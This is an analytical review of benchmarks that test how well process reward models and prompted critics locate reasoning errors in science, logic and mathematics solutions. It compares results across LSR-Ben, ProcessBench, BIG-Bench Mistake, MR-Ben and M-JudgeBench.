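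In the methane solution, the errors in steps 3 and 4 cancel out. An annotator who overlooked the first error would name step 4, but would probably switch to step 3 after reading a colleague's note about the chemical equation.

Sun and colleagues kept a solution only if at least two of the three annotators agreed at the end. They also removed solutions that the annotators had marked correct despite a wrong final answer, since the annotators had presumably missed an error. In total, they discarded about 15% of the solutions.

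### The mix of errors

The four science subjects differ a great deal in the errors that models make:

| Subject | Knowledge-based | Factual | Computational | Logical | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 43.5% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Computer science | 27.1% | 21.1% | 3.0% | 39.2% | 9.5% |
| Physics | 19.6% | 12.3% | 18.4% | 44.1% | 5.6% |
| Chemistry | 13.0% | 9.7% | 46.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |

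Logical errors make up between 80.7% (induction) and 94.5% (abduction) of the errors in the logic sets. Only LogiQA 2.0 has any knowledge-based errors, at 5.5%. These are rare because a model has few chances to get a fact wrong in a puzzle that requires no outside knowledge.

In this sample, models' wrong answers to chemistry problems came from calculation errors far more often than from knowledge-based errors. Biology is the only one of the nine subdomains where knowledge-based errors are the most common type.

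Because the errors are natural, their types are also unevenly spread over the benchmark. It contains about 207 knowledge-based errors, about 83 of them from biology, and about 148 computational errors, about 86 of them from chemistry. Comparing the two types is therefore partly a comparison between biology and chemistry. Logical errors make up 65.1% of the total, so an average over the whole benchmark mostly measures how well a verifier detects logical errors.

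### The main results

Sun and colleagues tested 13 PRMs and 11 prompted critics. The table gives F1 for six of them. The LSR-Ben average weights all nine subdomains equally, and the last two columns show the science and logic results separately.

| Verifier | Kind | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average | Four science subjects | Five logic sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.4 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
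| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8 | 28.7 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| VersaPRM | PRM | 51.5 | 34.1 | 30.3 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | prompted critic | 79.8 | 55.4 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | prompted critic | 72.7 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | prompted critic | 83.4 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 64.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and DeepSeek-V3.2 score nearly the same in mathematics, but the PRM is 18 points behind on LSR-Ben. Smaller models show a similar shift. Qwen3-8B, prompted as a critic, scored 59.3 on ProcessBench, far below Universal-PRM-7B, but averaged 34.5 on LSR-Ben, about 6 points above that PRM.

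VersaPRM, which was trained on more than mathematics, has the smallest drop in the table, partly because it starts from a much lower score. It outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in biology (F1 of 44.3 against 33.6) and by a wider margin in abduction (40.0 against 8.5). But it did worse in the other three sciences, and its F1 of 11.3 in deduction is among the lowest in that category.

The scores for prompted critics probably understate what such models can do. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with extended thinking (the long reasoning that some models write before they answer) switched off or set to a minimum. As of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon have not been tested on LSR-Ben. Some of the benchmark's solutions come from Claude models, but no Claude model has been tested as a verifier. The PRMs mostly build on language models from the Qwen2.5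 generation or earlier, so some of the gap between PRMs and prompted critics may be due to the age of the underlying models.

### Two ways to get a low F1

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an F1 of only 3.9 in abductive reasoning. It accepted 82.2% of the correct solutions but located the first wrong step in 2.0% of the flawed ones (4 out of 200). The 72-billion-parameter version did little better, accepting 83.2% of the correct solutions and locating the first wrong step in 4.5% of the flawed ones.

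DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed both PRMs on both measures, locating 61.5% of the errors and accepting 85.2% of the correct solutions.

An invented problem in the style of CauseLogics suggests why a PRM trained on mathematics might struggle. A fuse has blown. Under the rules, a burst pipe floods the cellar, and a flooded cellar blows the fuse. The possible causes include both the burst pipe and the flooded cellar, and the right answer is the burst pipe because it is the deeper cause. A solution that traces the blown fuse to the flooded cellar and stops there has applied a valid rule but mistaken an intermediate cause for the deepest one. A verifier that only checks whether each inference obeys the rules could easily miss this error.

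In inductive reasoning, the same 7B PRM had the opposite problem of rejecting correct solutions. It located 38.9% of the errors but accepted only 30.0% of the correct solutions. The most extreme case was ReasonEval-34B, another PRM, which also located 38.9% of the errors but accepted just 1.5% of the correct solutions. Its F1 of 2.9 was similar to the 3.9 of the PRM that approved nearly everything.

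### Longer solutions

Sun and colleagues report that LSR-Ben solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench. Errors are harder to locate exactly in longer solutions. A verifier that picked a step at random would have a one in seven chance of locating the error in a flawed 7-step solution, but one in fourteen in a 14-step solution. When more steps precede the error, a verifier also has more chances to flag a correct step before reaching it. This risk is often small in ProcessBench, where Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of first errors fall within the first six steps.

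Length does not seem to be the main cause of the drop. If it were, verifiers should also raise many more false alarms on correct solutions, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did not. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced this PRM and reported its accuracy on each part of ProcessBench. On average, the model accepted 86.7% of correct solutions on ProcessBench and 82.2% on LSR-Ben. In the four science subjects it accepted 89%, more than in mathematics, even though the solutions were longer. However, its accuracy on flawed solutions fell from 71.4% on ProcessBench to 26.7% on LSR-Ben.

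Early flags can't explain a drop that large. On LSR-Ben, the PRM flagged a step before the first error in 16.6% of flawed solutions. Even if it had correctly flagged the first error in all of those, its accuracy on flawed solutions would have been only 43%.

The remaining 56.7% are misses. Length could matter more for these, because a late flag also counts as a miss. Finer steps make late flags more common, since a thought that fills one step in ProcessBench might fill two in LSR-Ben. Counting the flags that came one step late would show how much of the miss rate they account for.

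A more direct check is to compare solutions of about the same length. The LogiQA 2.0 solutions average only 8.0 steps. The OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench are slightly longer, at about 8.8. Four verifiers have published results on both sets:

| Verifier | OlympiadBench: errors located | OlympiadBench: correct solutions accepted | LogiQA 2.0: errors located | LogiQA 2.0: correct solutions accepted |
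|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 67.9% | 82.0% | 23.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.7% | 85.5% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 35.7% | 87.3% | 9.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (prompted critic) | 31.0% | 94.1% | 10.5% | 93.5% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B provides the cleanest comparison. It was about equally strict in both sets, accepting almost the same share of correct solutions, but it located less than a third as many of the errors in LogiQA 2.0. Neither length nor a change in strictness can explain that difference.

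The drop for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is just as steep, so steep drops are not limited to PRMs. Part of this model's drop may come from the test procedure. Zheng and colleagues took the majority verdict of eight attempts, whereas Sun and colleagues averaged three runs, which gave the model 52.6 on ProcessBench instead of 58.0.

Solution length also doesn't predict the scores within LSR-Ben. Flawed FOLIO solutions average 22.8 steps, three times as many as flawed LogiQA 2.0 solutions, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located 23.2% of the errors in FOLIO and 23.0% in LogiQA 2.0. All of these comparisons concern logic. The science solutions average 12.6 to 13.7 steps, so no science set is short enough to match with ProcessBench in the same way.

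### Less certain labels

A verifier can also lose points because the benchmark's labels are wrong. LSR-Ben used annotators with bachelor's degrees, while ProcessBench used doctoral-level experts who had reference solutions. LSR-Ben also accepted a two-to-one majority instead of requiring three matching verdicts. It discarded about half the share of solutions that ProcessBench did, so it probably kept more disputed cases.

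Only two of the three annotators agreed on the label for 20.1% of the flawed solutions in physics, 30.4% in biology and 36.5% in LogiQA 2.0. This disagreement is a serious objection to the comparison above, which uses LogiQA 2.0. But even if every two-to-one label in that set were wrong, and all the errors Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located were among those with unanimous labels, the model would have located 26% of the unanimously labeled errors, less than half of the 55.7% it located in OlympiadBench.

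This calculation may be too generous in treating unanimous labels as reliable. Sun and colleagues credit the cross-checks for the high rate of agreement, so some annotators must have changed their minds after reading a colleague's argument. Such discussion corrects oversights like the one in the methane example, but it can also lead two hesitant annotators to follow a confident one who is mistaken. The 79.9% unanimity on flawed physics solutions is therefore not directly comparable with the 47.8% to 66.7% in ProcessBench, where extra annotators added their own verdicts and nobody revised earlier ones.

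### Different writers

The two benchmarks also contain solutions by different models. About two thirds of the solutions in ProcessBench come from Qwen models and the rest from Llama models. This difference matters particularly for the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, which Zhang and colleagues trained on solutions from the Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math series. Two Qwen2.5-Math models generated nearly a quarter of the solutions in ProcessBench, but none of the 15 models that generated solutions for LSR-Ben belongs to either series.

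Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that solutions vary with the model that wrote them. They used Qwen3-8B to convert solutions to the same problems into vectors, plotted the vectors in two dimensions and found that different models' solutions were often distributed quite differently. The plot can't show whether this affects error detection. A researcher could test that by having the models that wrote LSR-Ben's solutions solve ProcessBench problems, then running the same PRMs on the new solutions.

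In some of the logic sets, the model that wrote a solution is also a clue to whether it is correct. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 36 of the flawed MIRAGE solutions and 8 of the correct ones, while Kimi-K2 wrote 5 flawed and 27 correct. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 18 correct CauseLogics solutions and no flawed ones. A verifier biased toward the style of stronger models could accept more correct solutions without checking the logic, although that would not help it find the exact wrong step. The science sets are more balanced.

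The benchmarks may also differ in how many flawed solutions still reach the right answer, which might make the errors harder to catch. This seems to matter little for the strongest PRMs. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located 64.5% of the errors in Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, compared with 64.8% in all flawed Omni-MATH solutions. On OlympiadBench the figures were 62.7% and 67.9%. Even a benchmark containing only such solutions would therefore lower the model's score by only a few points.

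### What is left for the subject to explain

Prompted critics provide a rough control because they are tested on the same long solutions, with the same uncertain labels and unfamiliar writers, as the PRMs. The three critics in the main results scored 20 to 24 F1 points lower on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 41 points lower, and Universal-PRM-7B scored 49 points lower. If these shared difficulties explained the critics' entire drop, about half of the PRMs' drop would remain unexplained. This estimate is crude, since critics may also be worse at judging science and logic, but it suggests that PRMs trained on mathematics have a weakness of their own outside it.

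Problem difficulty, at least in the usual sense, is unlikely to be the missing factor. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's lowest score on any part of ProcessBench is 71.1, on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. Its highest score on any part of LSR-Ben is 49.4, on analogies between single-sentence stories, which most people would find much easier than the olympiad problems.

Yet the change of subject can't be the full explanation either. On the inserted errors in PRMBench-STEM, the same PRM did slightly better in science than in mathematics. Biology was its best subject on that benchmark but its worst of the four sciences on LSR-Ben. The two studies use different measures, so their numbers are not comparable, but if the only problem were too little knowledge of biology, the PRM should have struggled on both.

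The more plausible explanation is that natural errors leave fewer contradictions in the text than inserted ones. The PRM would then be weak at detecting errors that require knowledge or inference beyond the text. This would fit its poor result in biology, where such errors are most common, and its failure to detect missing causes in abduction. It remains a hypothesis, because nobody has yet tested the same verifiers on both natural and inserted errors in the same science problems.

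### Do PRMs overlook errors while critics over-report them?

Sun and colleagues also conclude, based on the four best verifiers of each kind, that PRMs tend to overlook errors and prompted critics tend to report too many. The PRMs had an average miss rate of 52.7%, compared with 26.6% for the critics. The PRMs' early-alarm rate was 22.7%, compared with 28.6% for the critics.

The difference in miss rates is large, while the difference in early alarms is much smaller. Both rates cover only flawed solutions, but a model that over-reports errors should also raise more false alarms on correct ones. Over the nine subdomains, the four prompted critics accepted an average of 73% of correct solutions and the four PRMs only 62%, so on this evidence the PRMs over-report errors, not the critics.

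Thresholds explain part of this result. Sun and colleagues set a separate threshold for each subject, but only five of the 13 PRMs needed one. Two of those five, Universal-PRM-7B and VersaPRM, are among the best four PRMs, yet they accepted only about half of the correct solutions. The rest of the best four, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL, gave verdicts without threshold tuning and accepted 82% and 67% of the correct solutions, respectively.

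Choosing a threshold by F1 tends to have this effect because, when a PRM finds few errors at its usual setting, making it stricter can raise F1 even if it causes many more false alarms. With its adjusted threshold, Universal-PRM-7B had an early-alarm rate of 34.4%, above the critics' average. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's threshold was not adjusted, so it may have missed some errors because that threshold suits mathematics.

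The tuned thresholds look unstable as well. VersaPRM accepted 81.6% of correct solutions in computer science but 10.5% in deduction. Universal-PRM-7B's acceptance rate ranged from 82.2% in physics to 11.0% in induction. Swings this large are a risk when each threshold is tuned on only 40 examples.

Some models are also exceptions to the general rule. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a prompted critic, accepted 89% of correct solutions and located only 13% of errors, missing more than any of the four best PRMs. ReasonEval-34B, a PRM, rejected about three quarters of the correct solutions. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted more correct solutions than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (87% against 82%) and located nearly twice as many errors (51% against 27%). A difference in strictness alone would have raised one of these figures and lowered the other, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must be better at telling right steps from wrong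 ones.

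## Other step-level tests outside mathematics

Some earlier benchmarks test error detection outside mathematics, so Sun and colleagues are only partly right to describe earlier PRM benchmarks as confined to it. PRMBench-STEM tests PRMs on inserted errors in three sciences. Two older benchmarks use natural errors. BIG-Bench Mistake (2023) covers logic puzzles, and MR-Ben (2024) covers science, medicine and code. But their main results are for prompted critics, and neither tests a PRM trained on mathematics.

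Even so, they help to show how much a change of subject alone lowers the scores, which LSR-Ben does not establish. BIG-Bench Mistake and MR-Ben come closer to isolating that effect because each includes mathematics and other subjects, with the same models writing the solutions and much the same labelling procedure across subjects.

### BIG-Bench Mistake: arithmetic beside logic puzzles

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, which contains 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task: multistep arithmetic, sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues (logical deduction), and closing a string of brackets correctly (Dyck languages). The researchers chose tasks that PaLM 2 often got wrong and in which people could recognise a mistake without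 expert knowledge.

At least three annotators read each solution in four of the tasks, and a program labelled most of the solutions in the bracket task. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance level). Disputed labels, a concern with LSR-Ben, are therefore unlikely to explain low scores on this benchmark.

For each of the four tasks, the researchers took 255 solutions with wrong final answers and 45 with right ones. In logical deduction, annotators found a mistake in 294 of the 300 solutions, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from flawed reasoning. In arithmetic, they found a mistake in only 238, so at least 17 solutions with wrong answers had no step marked as wrong. The annotators may have missed some mistakes, or the strict matching rule for final answers may have rejected some correct answers.

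The score is plain accuracy over all solutions, so a verifier that approves everything gets credit for every correct one. The table shows this baseline next to the results for GPT-4, the best of the five critics.

| Task | Average steps | Approving every solution | GPT-4, yes or no for each step | GPT-4, reasoning before each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 21% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
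| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 13% | 65.3% | 90.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 2% | 67.7% | 10.3% |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 11% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Dyck languages | 24.5 | about 8% | 44.3% | 41.0% |

Arithmetic was no easier for GPT-4 than the other tasks, and with yes-or-no verdicts it was the hardest. Solution length doesn't explain the order of difficulty, since GPT-4 did about as well on bracket solutions averaging 24.5 steps as on arithmetic solutions averaging 5.

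The prompt mattered more than the task. When GPT-4 reasoned before each verdict, its accuracy rose by 25 points on tracking and fell by 57 points on logical deduction. Tyen and colleagues found that critics accepted fewer correct solutions when they wrote more about each one, and suggest that more output gives more chances to report a mistake. Almost every logical deduction solution is flawed, so the extra reports there would mostly flag a step before the first real mistake. Whatever the reason, a ranking of subjects based on a single prompt deserves little trust.

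*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) updated these old results by rerunning the benchmark with models trained to reason at length, and concluded that such models can now identify errors in reasoning.

### A small trained verifier, and how accurate it would have to be

Tyen and colleagues also trained a verifier by fine-tuning a small version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in four of the tasks. They tested it on the fifth, which is close to testing a PRM on a subject outside its training. It located mistakes more accurately than a much larger PaLM 2 model did when prompted in tracking (37.7% to 18.0%) and word sorting (22.3% to 11.7%). Its lead was smaller in arithmetic (26.0% to 22.0%), and it was slightly behind in logical deduction (6.0% to 6.7%).

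The largest reported gain, from 11.0% to 33.6% on brackets, may not be real. The full bracket set has 986 solutions, and the researchers also drew a sample of 592 to match the other tasks. The trained model's unrounded score, 33.57%, corresponds to 331 out of 986 but to no whole number out of 592. The prompted model's score, 10.98%, corresponds to 65 out of 592. The two models therefore seem to have been tested on different sets. On the full set, a verifier that approved every solution would score 34.1%, slightly more than the trained model did. The clearest evidence that a verifier can apply what it learned to a new task therefore comes from tracking and word sorting.

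A further experiment by Tyen and colleagues roughly indicates how accurate a verifier must be to be useful. They told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was and had it rewrite the solution from that step. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and made at most 11% of the right answers wrong. They then replaced some of the true locations with false ones. For most tasks, the gain on wrong answers exceeded the loss on right ones once about 60 to 70% of the locations were correct. The small trained model fell well short of this, as did GPT-4, whose best average over the five tasks was 52.9%.

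### MR-Ben: seven subjects with the same writers

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows a broader comparison, with 5,975 solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and coding. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium wrote the solutions. The logic questions come from LogiQA, the coding questions from a set of programming problems called MHPP, and the rest from MMLU, the collection on which MMLU-Pro builds.

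An annotation company recruited annotators with at least a bachelor's degree and selected them by their results on a trial set in each subject. Two annotators labelled each solution, and a quality controller settled their disagreements. Other annotators then reviewed the labels, and senior reviewers checked a random 10% of the problems.

The instructions define the first error as an incorrect step that makes the right answer unreachable. Annotators also had to look for faulty reasoning behind right answers, and these two requirements can conflict. In the methane solution, the two false steps cancel out, so the right answer was still reachable after the first one, and annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to mark that step as an error.

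Outside coding, solutions average between 5.1 and 6.8 steps, with the first error around step 3, so length has little effect on comparisons between these subjects. In coding, each line of code counts as a step, and the average solution has 32.5 steps.

Zeng and colleagues asked critics to decide whether a solution was correct, name the first wrong step and explain the error. They combined the results into one number:

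MR-Score = w₁ · max(0, MCC) + w₂ · A + w₃ · R

A is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic identifies the step with the error, and R is the share in which it also gives the right reason. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the critic separates flawed solutions from correct ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is chance. The researchers chose the weights to spread the models' scores as widely as possible. GPT-4-Turbo graded the explanations and agreed with the researchers' grading on 92% of a sample.

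The next table gives MR-Scores, as percentages, for critics given no worked examples. The third column averages the eight models that scored at least 30 overall, excluding OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer.

| Subject | Correct solutions | Average of eight models | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.2% | 38.9 | 42.6 | 68.5 | 69.8 |
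| Physics | 47.8% | 38.1 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 62.2 |
| Chemistry | 45.0% | 40.1 | 48.2 | 55.2 | 60.6 |
| Biology | 59.6% | 38.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | 31.0% | 33.6 | 47.9 | 45.9 | 54.3 |
| Coding | 31.1% | 38.8 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 65.1 |
| Logic | 51.1% | 28.3 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The eight ordinary models did about equally well in mathematics and the three basic sciences, worse in medicine, and much worse in logic. With the two o1 models included, logic was the lowest-scoring subject for eight of the ten. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low logic scores to the intricate logical operations that LogiQA requires. Its questions also average 155 words, compared with 44 in mathematics, so a critic has more text to check each step against.

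The o1 models improved on GPT-4o much more in mathematics than in other subjects. o1-mini scored 26 points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics, 10.5 higher in physics and 7 higher in chemistry, but slightly lower in biology, medicine, logic and coding. o1-preview improved on GPT-4o in every subject, with the largest gain in mathematics (27 points) and the smallest in biology (6 points).

Zeng and colleagues credit the o1 models' success to searching through possible solutions and reflecting on them. If that made a critic better at checking reasoning of any kind, the gains should have been more even. Perhaps longer reasoning helps most where a critic can redo the step, or perhaps the o1 models were trained mainly on mathematics. MR-Ben's results can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because the researchers had no access to the details of the models' training.

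### How far to trust the comparison

The sets differ in how many of their solutions are correct, and this affects the MCC. Suppose a critic recognises 80% of flawed solutions and accepts 80% of correct ones in every subject. Its MCC would be 0.59 in biology but only 0.48 in mathematics, where 16.2% of the solutions are correct. The MR-Score therefore understates how well critics do in mathematics. The eight ordinary models may have a small advantage in mathematics that does not appear in the table, and the o1 models' advantage is probably larger than it looks.

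The errors may also differ in difficulty. The models that wrote the solutions were weak at mathematics and may have made mistakes that a strong critic finds obvious. In that case, o1-mini's high score would partly reflect how much better it was at mathematics than those models.

Small differences between subjects are not meaningful, because scores also depend on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, Yi-Large fell from 36.5 to 20.6 in mathematics and GPT-4o-mini fell from 33.9 to 25.1 in medicine. The o1 models' scores changed less, and these models kept their lead in mathematics.

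### Right step, wrong reason

MR-Ben required critics to explain each error, so it also shows how often they understood the errors they located. Zeng and colleagues took 100 flawed solutions from each subject. GPT-4-Turbo named the right step in 40.9% of them and also gave the right reason in 37.9%, so it nearly always understood the errors it located. Llama3-8B named the right step in 15.5% but also gave the right reason in only 6.6%. In more than half of the solutions where it named the right step, it had either guessed or objected to something else in that step.

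This matters for every benchmark that scores only the location of an error, including ProcessBench and LSR-Ben, and especially for PRMs that return only a number for each step.

In a second round, the researchers told the critics in advance that every solution contained an error. Llama3-70B then located 34.6% of the errors, up from 14.5%, so many of its earlier misses came from accepting flawed solutions as correct. GPT-4-Turbo improved only from 40.9% to 41.6%. Either it already detected most flawed solutions or being told about the errors didn't help it, and its difficulty was locating them.

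### Inserted errors that leave the answer right

Most flawed solutions end in a wrong answer, so a capable critic can solve the problem itself, notice that the answers differ and then look for the cause. A test can prevent this by inserting an error into a solution but keeping the correct final answer. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this in part of M-JudgeBench, a benchmark of questions about images.

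The test uses fairly easy questions that several models answered correctly. A language model was prompted to insert an error into one solution to each question. Each altered solution contains either a misreading of the image, a flaw in the logic, or an incidental slip such as a misspelling or two swapped digits. This produced 738 pairs, each with a correct solution and an altered one. The judge sees both and picks the better, so guessing scores 50%.

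Other parts of the benchmark use natural errors, pairing a solution that reached the right answer with one that did not. The first column of results below covers pairs of short solutions by the same model.

| Judge | Natural errors | Inserted: image | Inserted: logic | Inserted: incidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 56.8% | 96.8% | 97.5% | 82.1% |
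| GLM-4.5V | 57.1% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| GLM-4.5V, thinking | 61.4% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| R1-Reward | 51.2% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 63.1% |

R1-Reward is trained to judge pairs of responses, and the others are general models given a prompt. Chen and colleagues did not test any PRMs that score individual steps.

All five models did far better on inserted errors than on natural ones, and thinking widened the gap for GLM-4.5V. It raised the model's accuracy on incidental slips from 68% to 99% but added only 4 points on natural errors. Thinking lets a model compare two nearly identical texts line by line, but that comparison doesn't show which of two independent solutions is right.

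The published examples suggest another reason why the inserted errors are easy to detect. One question shows a family tree and asks how a disease is inherited. In its opening observations, the spoiled solution changes an affected daughter into a son, but its later analysis still calls the same person female. A judge could reject this solution without looking at the image. In another example, a solution correctly identifies a mitochondrion, and the supposed flaw in its logic includes the claim that chloroplasts have three membranes, when they have two. That is a factual error, so the high scores for "logic" don't measure logic alone.

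These results support the idea that natural errors are harder to detect because they leave fewer contradictions in the text, but they can't prove it. The inserted errors come from easier questions, and each pair of solutions differs in only a few words, which makes the choice easier whatever the error is. Choosing between two solutions is also a different task from locating an error in a single one, which is what a PRM has to do.

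Another part of M-JudgeBench shows how strongly the appearance of reasoning influences a judge. Chen and colleagues paired a correct answer that had no reasoning with a full solution that reached a wrong answer, and instructed models to judge between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer in 23.3% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 4.4%.

### Steps in code and agent tasks

In code and in agent tasks, where a language model operates software, a step is often not a claim. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes WebRewardBench, which tests how well reward models score the clicks, form entries and page changes made by models that browse the web. It builds on a collection of 40,000 pairs of actions, with the better action in each pair marked.

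An agent that clicks the wrong link has made a mistake, but it hasn't made a false statement, such as giving the wrong molar mass. The agent can go back, and two quite different actions may both lead to the goal. The verifier therefore has to judge progress, which is closer to what labels from repeated completion measure than to the first-error task. A PRM could be good at judging progress and poor at finding false statements, or the reverse.

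Zheng and colleagues argue in the survey that PRMs transfer less well between fields than ORMs do, partly because each field needs its own definition of a step. This is a reasonable argument about labels, but it is not the result of a direct test. An ORM trained on mathematics answers might transfer just as badly.

A computer can run code to check it, but most statements about biology have no comparable test. According to the survey, CodePRM used the results of running programs to label steps for training.

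Results on MR-Ben hint that familiarity with a subject may not be enough to find errors in it. DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model specialised in code, outscored the general DeepSeek-7B in all seven subjects, but its lead was 5 points in coding and 8 in chemistry, so the specialisation brought no particular benefit in coding. This evidence is weak because both models scored very low overall, at 10.2 and 3.7.

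### Where the tests agree and where they clash

The results of MR-Ben and LSR-Ben agree most clearly for verifiers that are especially strong in mathematics. On MR-Ben, o1-mini scored 23 points lower in biology than in mathematics. On LSR-Ben, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did worse in biology than in the other three sciences. Because o1-mini is a prompted critic, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a PRM, and different people labelled the two benchmarks, the match is some evidence that skill in checking mathematics does not carry over fully to biology.

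LogiQA-style questions were also difficult in both benchmarks, but this agreement is weaker confirmation because the questions come from two editions of the same dataset. With at least one of the prompts, GPT-4 was better at finding mistakes in BIG-Bench Mistake's logical deduction than in its arithmetic, so logic in general is not necessarily hard to check.

Tests with inserted errors and tests with natural errors give conflicting results, as PRMBench-STEM and LSR-Ben do for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in biology. On M-JudgeBench, strong general models caught nearly all the inserted errors but often scored close to chance on natural ones. The way researchers obtain the errors may therefore affect scores more than the subject does.

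Results for ordinary prompted critics also conflict. On LSR-Ben, critics scored well below their ProcessBench results, whereas the eight ordinary models on MR-Ben did about as well in the basic sciences as in mathematics. One explanation is that most of the drop on LSR-Ben comes from its longer solutions and less certain labels. But the critics tested on LSR-Ben are newer and may resemble the o1 models, whose average in the three basic sciences was 11 to 16 points below their score in mathematics. If so, the change of subject could explain much of the drop.

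Running a mathematics-trained PRM on MR-Ben would directly test whether its error detection carries over to science. MR-Ben labels naturally occurring errors in mathematics and science solutions from the same three models, so a large gap between the subjects would be hard to attribute to solution length or a change of benchmark.

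## Knowledge-based errors compared with computational errors

In the LSR-Ben paper, Sun and colleagues concluded that PRMs are worse at identifying knowledge-based errors, while prompted critics are worse at detecting computational ones. This conclusion appears in the abstract of the first two versions, from May 2026. The later version drops it from the abstract but keeps it in the text.

The evidence is the miss rate for each type of error. These are the later version's figures for the strongest verifiers of each kind:

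| Verifier | Knowledge-based errors missed | Computational errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| *Average of the four best PRMs* | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 54.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| VersaPRM | 69.6% | 67.6% |
| *Average of the four best critics* | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 36.2% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.9% | 18.9% |

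On this measure, the claim looks fairly solid for PRMs. All three PRMs in the table missed a larger share of knowledge-based errors than of computational ones, although VersaPRM's gap is only 2 points. For the fourth PRM, Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL, the averages imply miss rates of about 73% for knowledge-based errors and 57% for computational ones. Knowledge-based errors also stand out against the other types. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B missed 72.5% of them, compared with 48.2% of factual errors and 56.4% of logical ones.

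Only two of the four prompted critics, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, miss computational errors more often than knowledge-based ones. In the first version three did, including Gemini 3 Flash, which missed 37.2% of knowledge-based errors and 47.3% of computational ones. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, shows the opposite pattern. The gap between the critics' average miss rates now comes almost entirely from GPT-5.5. The other three average almost the same for both types, at 33.3% for knowledge-based errors and 34.0% for computational ones. Weakness in arithmetic therefore seems to be a problem with particular models, not with prompted critics in general.

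The benchmark has only about 207 knowledge-based errors and 148 computational ones, so chance could also affect the comparison. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the 20-point difference in miss rates has a 95% range of about 10 to 30 points, so sampling alone is unlikely to have produced it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 4.5-point difference is much less certain, with a range of −5 to 14 points. These ranges assume that every label is correct and that the solutions are independent.

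### How early alarms hide misses

A verifier can have a lower miss rate without finding more errors. Each flawed solution is counted as an early alarm, an exact hit or a miss, so if the verifier flags a correct step before the error, that solution can't count as a miss.

Early alarms, where a model flags a step before the first actual error, are more likely when the error comes late. Computational errors may come later than knowledge-based ones, because solutions often state facts before calculating with them. Sun and colleagues don't give positions by error type, but the rates of early alarms are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B raised an early alarm in 7.7% of the solutions with knowledge-based errors and in 20.9% of those with computational errors.

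Two other measures account for this. The first is the share of exact hits, which for this PRM is 100 − 7.7 − 72.5 = 19.8% on knowledge-based errors and 100 − 20.9 − 52.7 = 26.4% on computational ones. The second is the share of misses among solutions with no early alarm, which is 72.5 / 92.3 = 78.5% for knowledge-based errors and 52.7 / 79.1 = 66.6% for computational ones.

The table gives both measures for seven verifiers. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash come from the first version of the benchmark.

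| Verifier | Exact hits: knowledge | Exact hits: computation | Missed, if no early alarm: knowledge | Missed, if no early alarm: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
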